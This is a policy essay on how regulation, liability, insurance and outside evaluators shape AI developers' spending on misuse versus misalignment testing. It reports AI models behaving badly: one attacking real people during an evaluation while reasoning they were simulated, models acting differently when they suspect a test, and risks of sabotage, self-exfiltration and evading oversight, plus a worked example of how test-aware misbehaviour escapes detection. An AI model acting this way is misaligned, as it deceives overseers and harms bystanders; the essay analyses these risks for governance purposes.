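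Attacking a model tests its safeguards more directly than reading documents about them. FAR.AI, a research organisation, measured what it would cost to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on the other two models could be broken for less than $300 each. A regulator could learn more from that comparison than from written descriptions of the four models' safeguards, though it covers only misuse.

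### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by failing to follow its own safety framework. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI described in its report as its first launch at the framework's "High" level for cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but applied the associated safeguards as a precaution.

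The dispute is about which safeguards the High level required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework calls for special measures at that level to stop a model from going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those measures in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra measures were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to act autonomously over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the report it released with the model.

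OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But an unclear promise does little to restrain a model launch if the developer can settle its meaning that same day. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify a material change to its framework, so the Attorney General could ask whether OpenAI had clarified its framework or changed it. OpenAI could answer that it had only explained what the framework meant all along.

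As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 the Attorney General had neither brought a case over the allegation nor cleared OpenAI. His November lawsuit is about the later intrusion at Hugging Face.

The case may also discourage developers from rating their models cautiously. OpenAI rated its model High when it wasn't sure it had to, and that rating gave the Midas Project the basis for its complaint. A company's lawyers might now advise it to wait for definitive evidence before adopting a higher rating. Legislators could reduce that risk by letting a developer adopt a higher rating as a precaution, as long as it stated in advance which safeguards would follow.

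### When the model suspects a test

A developer can test carefully and report honestly, and still get a misleading result because the model behaves differently when it is being tested. This weakens tests for misalignment much more than tests of ability, such as the virology questions.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) describes an alignment evaluation of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't prove that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything, because a model can consider the possibility without believing it, and it might behave the same way in either case.

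A model that behaves better when it detects a test can hide a problem from evaluators, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model misbehaved in 20% of the situations it treated as real, but never in those it treated as possible tests. If it treated 96% of the evaluators' cases as possible tests, they would see bad behaviour in only 0.8% of cases. They would have a 45% chance of seeing none in 100 cases, and the developer could then truthfully report a perfect score. Running 1,000 cases would almost certainly reveal the problem, but no number of cases would help if the model treated every one as a possible test.

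Anthropic has tried to find out whether its models act differently when they suspect they are being tested. It examined their internal activity during automated audits and scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model look better or worse. Anthropic could investigate this by weakening the internal signals that accompany suspicion, rerunning the audit and comparing the results.

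Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested in simulations of a cyber incident, and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of being tested. If it comes from awareness, the developer may have a better-looking report for a model that is no safer.

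The incident took place during one of AISI's evaluations, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated it in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer that follows this advice can't dismiss a bad result by saying the model knew it was only a test.

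Regulators could require developers to report how often a model suspected it was being tested. A limit on that figure would be riskier, because a developer could meet it by training the model not to mention its suspicions, and evaluators would then know less. The legal scholar Christoph Winter argues more generally in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI undermines accountability when people can't monitor it.

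### Bringing evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators are the obvious remedy when a company assesses its own models, and OpenAI values them as a protection against "self-confirmation", but developers still have a lot of control over who tests what. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company released the model in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Other outsiders had tested versions of the model, so this didn't necessarily breach the EU code, and AISI has no legal power to make developers submit their models.

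Even a willing developer may invite outside evaluators too late. These evaluators have often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face intrusion, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company before any outsider saw it. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't examine by querying a finished model.

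In September, leaders of frontier companies promised to let outside evaluators work on the inside with access like an employee's. The following month, Anthropic announced that six people from METR had such access and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

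OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its own agreement in unusual detail:

- Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to review some of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. They can read models' raw reasoning and examine at least one model that only OpenAI uses.
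- They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and workspace, but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. It must approve the people Transluce sends.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

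The last restriction is the most troublesome. One of the models in the Hugging Face intrusion was unreleased, and if Transluce found similar behaviour in another unreleased model, it could tell the board committee but not the public. The committee may well act on a warning, but customers, insurers and other developers would have no way of knowing about the behaviour.

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run the pilot, but considers it a retreat from Altman's pledge. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, so the pilot may be a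 first step.

Apollo Research has a longer assignment, in which a team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the company's controls, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is valuable because readers who know what an evaluator couldn't see can judge how far to trust a reassuring conclusion.

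Embedded evaluators can catch several of the shortcuts in the virology example because they can see which version the company tested and when it chose the threshold, but they can't make the company respond. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Embedded evaluators also have less power than the bank examiners Anthropic compares them to. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can order it to change, whereas an AI company can let a voluntary agreement with evaluators expire.

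### Licensed verification bodies

A law could make outside checking permanent. Under one approach, a government licenses private bodies to test AI models or audit companies, and developers have to use one of them. The licensed testers that Anthropic's chief executive wants and the private certifiers in California's SB 813 are both examples.

A verifier that developers choose and pay may lose customers if it fails too many models. The AI Safety Index counts payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to their outside testers as a limit on those testers' independence.

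Good evidence that compliance can stop at paperwork comes from Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a two-year experiment on this system in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories reduced their pollution.

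A licensing scheme for AI could copy most of this. Developers would pay a levy, the regulator would choose the verifier, and a second team would repeat a few tests. Insurers, which can't easily check a developer's claims today, could use the results too.

Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because very few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or alignment risks. Many of their staff have worked for the developers or may want to, which is presumably why OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Measuring chimney smoke is also much simpler than judging whether a model would act against its developer. Even a fully independent verifier could certify a model that behaved differently because it detected the test.

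The regulator would have to judge the verifiers as well. If it licensed them on paperwork alone, developers would look for the most lenient one, and verification would become paperwork too. The regulator could guard against this by testing every verifier on the same model with a known flaw, such as an ability that researchers had trained it to hide, and withdrawing the licences of those that failed to find it.

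### In defence of paperwork

Documents can still constrain a company. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise only because OpenAI had put it in writing. In its lawsuit, California similarly compares what OpenAI told the public about its test environment with what the company allegedly did. An engineer who sees colleagues cancel a promised evaluation can point to the written commitment.

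Published documents also let outsiders see when a company backs away from its commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers compared current frameworks with older versions and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. The companies still changed their policies, but they had to do so publicly and face criticism. Writing a policy down can also improve a company's own decisions, since a team that has to name the person responsible for a threshold may discover that no one has that responsibility.

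This defence works best for specific promises. A prosecutor can check whether a company kept a promise to "test the model without safeguards at least four weeks before release", but not a promise to "conduct appropriate testing". But a law that penalises broken promises gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones, as with the shortened laboratory trial described earlier.

Legislators could counter this without choosing the tests themselves. They could require every developer to report which version of the model it tested, which tools the model could use, how many times the model refused to answer, when the developer set the threshold and what the developer did about the result. Developers already have this information, so reporting it would take a few hours. In the virology example, readers would learn that 120 of the model's 192 wrong answers were refusals.

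## Which risks are priced and which are not

Existing rules give developers a real financial reason to test for CBRN and cyber misuse, at least if they sell models in the EU. They give developers much less reason to look for misalignment, and almost none to study its causes. The table rates how far each channel could change what a developer spends on a risk. "Moderate" means the channel alone could lead some developers to spend more, and "weak" means it usually couldn't.

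| Risk | Statute | Liability | Insurance | Procurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | Moderate in the EU, weak in the US | Weak to moderate | None known | Weak |
| Cyber offence | Moderate in the EU, weak in the US | Weak | None known | Weak |
| Harmful manipulation | Weak in the EU, none in the US | Moderate for harm to individual users, weak for harm to society | None known | None |
| Misalignment and loss of control | Weak | Weak, though California's lawsuit could change that | Weak, and only for small failures | None |
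| Internal deployment | Weak | Weak, with the same exception | None known | None |
| Theft of model weights | Moderate in the EU, weak in the US | Weak | None known | Weak, though the Pentagon's planned security rules may help |
| Harms too large for anyone to pay | Depends on the risk that causes them | None above what the developer owns | None above the policy limit | None |

The insurance column is nearly empty partly because the liability column is weak. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause unless liability does so first. An insurer has little reason to ask for a biological test if no court is likely to make the developer pay for an outbreak. The procurement column is weak because most agencies ask only whether a model suits their own work.

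### Weapons and cyberattacks

CBRN misuse does best on the four questions. The EU code and the American laws all name it. The code also requires state-of-the-art evaluations by both the developer and outsiders, and the AI Office can examine the results. In the earlier example, even a 1% chance of the maximum EU fine outweighed the whole cost of testing if the tests didn't delay the launch. A developer that sells only in the United States could still choose a weak test.

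Evaluators have also made some progress in deciding what counts as a bad result. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Amazon researchers, sets thresholds of 4% to 55% for the reliability of attacks planned with a model's help. One threshold comes from a dataset of 23 known thefts. The model they tested exceeded the radiological threshold of 7%, so the researchers recommended investigating why, adding safeguards and testing again.

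Few developers are that precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company 0% for quantifying the risk it would tolerate, because it relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes misuse evaluation in general as methodologically immature and often opaque. The law therefore gives developers a stronger incentive to run CBRN tests than to run them well.

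Liability is weaker for cyberattacks than for CBRN weapons because many American courts don't compensate purely financial losses. But the US government has put pressure on developers in a way that doesn't fit any of the four columns. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over their cyber capabilities.

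At the earlier figure of $5.5 million per day of delay, a two-week restriction like this would cost a developer $77 million. But the developer pays that because its model is capable, regardless of how carefully it tested the model. A developer that ran a better test and found more capability might even face a longer restriction, which gives it a reason to test less thoroughly.

### Manipulation

Harmful manipulation is one of the EU code's four named risks, so signatories have to evaluate it. SB 53 and the laws modelled on it do not include harmful manipulation.

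Lawsuits put some pressure on developers when a chatbot harms a particular person. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. But the code's definition concerns larger harms, such as distorting the beliefs of a whole population. If a model shifted 2% of voters through thousands of misleading conversations, hardly any voter could prove a loss that a court would compensate.

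Federal buyers require models to give them politically neutral answers, but that rule doesn't require testing how well a model could persuade people on someone else's behalf.

### Stolen models

The EU code is unusually specific about preventing theft of a model's weights (its parameters). According to Samwald and colleagues, developers should keep a registry of every stored copy, encrypt the copies with at least 256-bit security and recheck who has access at least every six months. An outside reviewer can check most of these measures in a way that nobody can yet check a model's intentions.

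Developers would protect their models anyway, because a stolen copy could help a competitor, but that incentive covers only part of the danger. If a criminal group stole a model and used it only to attack hospitals, the developer might lose few sales, while the hospitals and their patients would bear most of the harm. The victims could sue, but they would have to show that the attackers used the stolen model.

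### Models used inside the company

A developer can gain a lot from using a powerful model before releasing it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public that the company's core plan is to have AI help build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If using a new model internally brought the next launch forward by 30 days, the gain at $5.5 million a day would be $165 million, compared with a maximum SB 53 penalty of $1 million.

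SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use, but developers decide how to assess it and send the state only confidential summaries. The EU code covers a model throughout its development but requires the full assessment only before the model goes on the market, so a company could use a model internally for months after running only quick evaluations. Signatories must eventually describe how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which helps the AI Office understand that use, though usually only after it has occurred.

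California's lawsuit over the July 2026 intrusion is the first serious attempt to make a developer pay for dangerous conduct inside the company. If the state wins, the liability rating for internal deployment should rise.

### Harms too large for anyone to pay

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. That could cover a $50 billion disaster in full, but only about 13% of a $1 trillion disaster and 1.3% of a $10 trillion one. Victims might get even less, because Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, and its suppliers would have claims on the same money.

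Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, any further harm costs the company nothing. Shareholders' losses are similarly capped at the value of their shares. Liability would also not apply if an AI system killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also warns that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes the filing for including little about risks to everyone else.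 Securities law mainly protects investors, so such a filing was unlikely to make up for the gap in liability.

Only a statute can price these harms properly, because a regulator can fine a developer for skipping a precaution long before a disaster happens. Lawmakers then need to estimate the harm that the precaution would prevent. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is difficult because analysts can't assign probabilities to disasters they haven't thought of, and they tend to assume that future disasters will resemble past ones. The paper proposes systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios and combining them with quantitative analysis. The resulting estimates would be very uncertain, but leaving these harms out would value them at zero.

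### Is misalignment really unpriced?

The EU code and SB 53 both name loss of control, which is evidence against the claim that misalignment is unpriced. The code gives loss of control the same status as CBRN weapons. A developer that finds measurable risk levels unsuitable can use different criteria for other systemic risks, but not for loss of control. The legislature's findings in *California SB 53* (2025) refer to catastrophic risks from "malfunctions" as well as malicious use.

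After Anthropic disclosed a breach in October, President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned that companies must disclose incidents involving their models immediately or face unspecified consequences, Eastland reported. The task force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control" at its first meeting, according to Hashim and Irwin. A developer that completely ignored misalignment would now be taking some legal and political risk.

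But a developer can satisfy much of this without finding out whether its model is misaligned. The code's wording arguably lets the developer assess loss of control by measuring what the model can do, and the developer sets its own thresholds. Under SB 53, a developer mainly has to describe its approach and follow it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) acknowledges that the law holds developers to their own commitments but argues that "mere transparency is insufficient".

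Suppose a developer can assess loss of control in two ways. For $500,000, it can check whether its model can escape from a test network. For $5 million, it can also run thousands of realistic simulations to find out how often the model tries. If the AI Office will certainly accept the cheaper assessment, the law gives the developer no reason to spend the other $4.5 million.

The developer can't be certain of that, however. The maximum EU fine in the earlier example was $1.5 billion, so if using the cheaper assessment carried a 0.3% chance of that fine, the expected fine would equal the extra cost of the better assessment. If the likely fine were a tenth of the maximum, the chance would need to be 3%. The EU rules could therefore make better tests of misalignment worth their cost to the developer, even if enforcement is fairly rare.

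Making the developer act on the results would be much harder. If the simulations reveal a problem that takes 12 weeks to fix, the delay costs the developer about $460 million, so waiting would be cheaper only if it expected more than a 31% chance of the maximum fine. A developer that cares only about money might prefer not to run a test that could reveal such an expensive problem. Evaluation awareness makes this worse, since even a developer that pays for the simulations may get a falsely reassuring result.

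Liability doesn't fill the gap yet. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas identifies foreseeability and causation as the main difficulties when a model fails unexpectedly. A victim of misuse can at least point to a criminal whose plan the developer should have anticipated. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to make companies answer for their agents' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

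Misalignment is therefore partly priced. Ignoring it could be expensive in the EU, and possibly in California after the lawsuit. But developers face little pressure to investigate it well, and even less to delay a profitable model because of it.

### Testing, containment and research into causes

A developer can test for misaligned behaviour, contain it so that it does less damage, or study why it happens. The law treats these activities very differently.

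The EU code comes closest to making developers pay for testing. It lists a tendency towards "colluding" with other AI systems as a source of systemic risk, and it requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Developers must also report the limitations of their safeguards. One of the code's examples is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to detect. A company that had trained its model to look good on alignment tests would have to tell the AI Office about this problem if it followed the code honestly.

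Developers have more reason to pay for containment. The code requires protection against models that copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work, and SB 53 requires a plan for models that evade oversight. California wants a court to order OpenAI to improve its practices. An escape also harms identifiable organisations quickly and leaves records that a court can examine. OpenAI may have introduced its new monitoring after the July intrusion mainly to protect itself and its reputation, but California's investigation gave it another reason.

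No rule makes developers pay for research into the causes of misalignment. The introduction to the EU code encourages them to advance the science of safety, but none of its commitments requires them to fund basic research. A regulator would struggle to justify fining a company for failing to make a discovery.

Such research is much needed. According to The State of AI, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Better tests and stronger containment would give the company more time to develop a plan, but wouldn't provide one.

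Competition makes companies spend too little on safety research because each company keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose a $100 million research programme would reduce expected losses by $30 million at each of five developers. Together they would save $150 million, so the programme is worth running, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $70 million. A mutual insurer could solve this by charging all five. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) includes shared safety research among the purposes of such an insurer. Governments could also pay for the research directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which followed an international meeting in May, sets out priorities that its organisers hope will attract public and private money.

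Some alignment research could increase the risk of misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for making a model follow people's intentions more closely could also make it more useful to a terrorist. The paper recommends that alignment researchers assess this danger whenever they publish a new technique. A funder could make this assessment a condition of its grants.

### Where the effort goes now

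If the rules favour work on misuse, developers' budgets might show it, but published accounts aren't detailed enough. Epoch AI, a research organisation, breaks down spending at Anthropic and two other AI companies. It separates computing for research and development from other computing, and staff costs for all but Anthropic, but it has no separate category for safety. Comparable figures on safety staff don't seem to be public, and nobody appears to have counted how many evaluations in 2026 system cards test for misuse and how many for misalignment.

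Published research gives a partial picture. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified AI safety papers by subject:

| Subject | Share of safety papers in 2020 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding of models | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | 60% |
| Agent foundations, the most theoretical work | 17.6% | 0.6% |

These figures fit the idea that researchers have moved from understanding models towards attacking and restraining them. They don't prove that attention has shifted from misalignment to misuse, because a defence against manipulation of a model can help with either. The number of papers on a topic can also grow while its share falls. If the total number of safety papers had risen tenfold, the number on interpretability would still have grown almost sixfold.

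The new laws can't have caused much of this change, since the EU's duties began in August 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Whose Safety?* attributes the change to the shift in research towards large language models. Papers are also a poor guide to research inside companies. One commenter on *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* objects that developers publish little of their work on making frontier models more capable, so nobody can calculate what share of their total effort goes to safety.

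When a departing researcher accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", the company cited its scaling policy and its tests for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's share filing mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Both the response and the filing are consistent with Anthropic finding misuse testing easier to explain, but neither shows how it divides its budget.

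Outside evaluators have given misalignment more attention since the July intrusion. The Apollo Research and Transluce assessments at OpenAI both focus on misalignment, and Apollo's alone will take about two person-years. OpenAI agreed to both assessments voluntarily. They followed the intrusion more closely than they followed any new legal duty, but the EU's enforcement powers and California's investigation both began in August, so the causes are hard to separate.

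The AI Office may already have better evidence, because each model report under the code must describe the access and other resources that the developer gave its evaluation teams. If the office asked companies to break this down by risk, it could compare how many hours and how much computing they use to test for loss of control and for CBRN risks. Publishing an industry average wouldn't reveal any company's secrets.

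### Should the law wait for valid tests?

One view is that legislators should not regulate misalignment until researchers can measure it. A law requiring models to pass today's tests might reward the developer whose model was best at recognising when it was being tested. Fault-based liability could also work badly, because a court can't say what a reasonable company would have tested if the experts don't know. No-fault liability would avoid that question, but Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, warns that it might not work, could hold back open-source AI and might push AI companies to compete with their own customers.

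The opposing view is that good tests won't appear unless somebody has to pay for not having them. Developers have the models, computing and internal records that researchers need. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that nobody can completely remove the danger that advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure, and that American law already has a framework for activities with such dangers. A developer liable for every escape, however careful it had been, would have its own reason to find out which tests predict escapes. In the title of their essay, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) argue for acting early.

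Car exhaust is an encouraging precedent. In 1970, Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in new cars' exhaust by about 90% within a few years, before they had the technology. The companies got extensions, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. The law worked partly because inspectors could measure what came out of the exhaust pipe. Nobody can measure misalignment that reliably, so a similar deadline for AI could produce models that only behave well during inspections.

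That is a strong reason not to set a pass mark yet, but a much weaker reason to postpone duties that don't depend on one. Legislators could already require developers to secure their test environments, report escapes that hurt nobody and disclose how they tested for misalignment. They could also charge developers a levy to fund research, which wouldn't require judging any model.

The law could also press developers to improve their tests. Researchers can deliberately train a model to have a hidden flaw, making it a "model organism", and then check whether a test detects the flaw. The EU code already lists this among its examples of evaluation methods. If a developer's test caught the flaw in six of ten such models, regulators could publish that detection rate and expect it to improve. The rate could still overstate how well the test works, because a planted flaw may be easier to find than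 one that arose during ordinary training.
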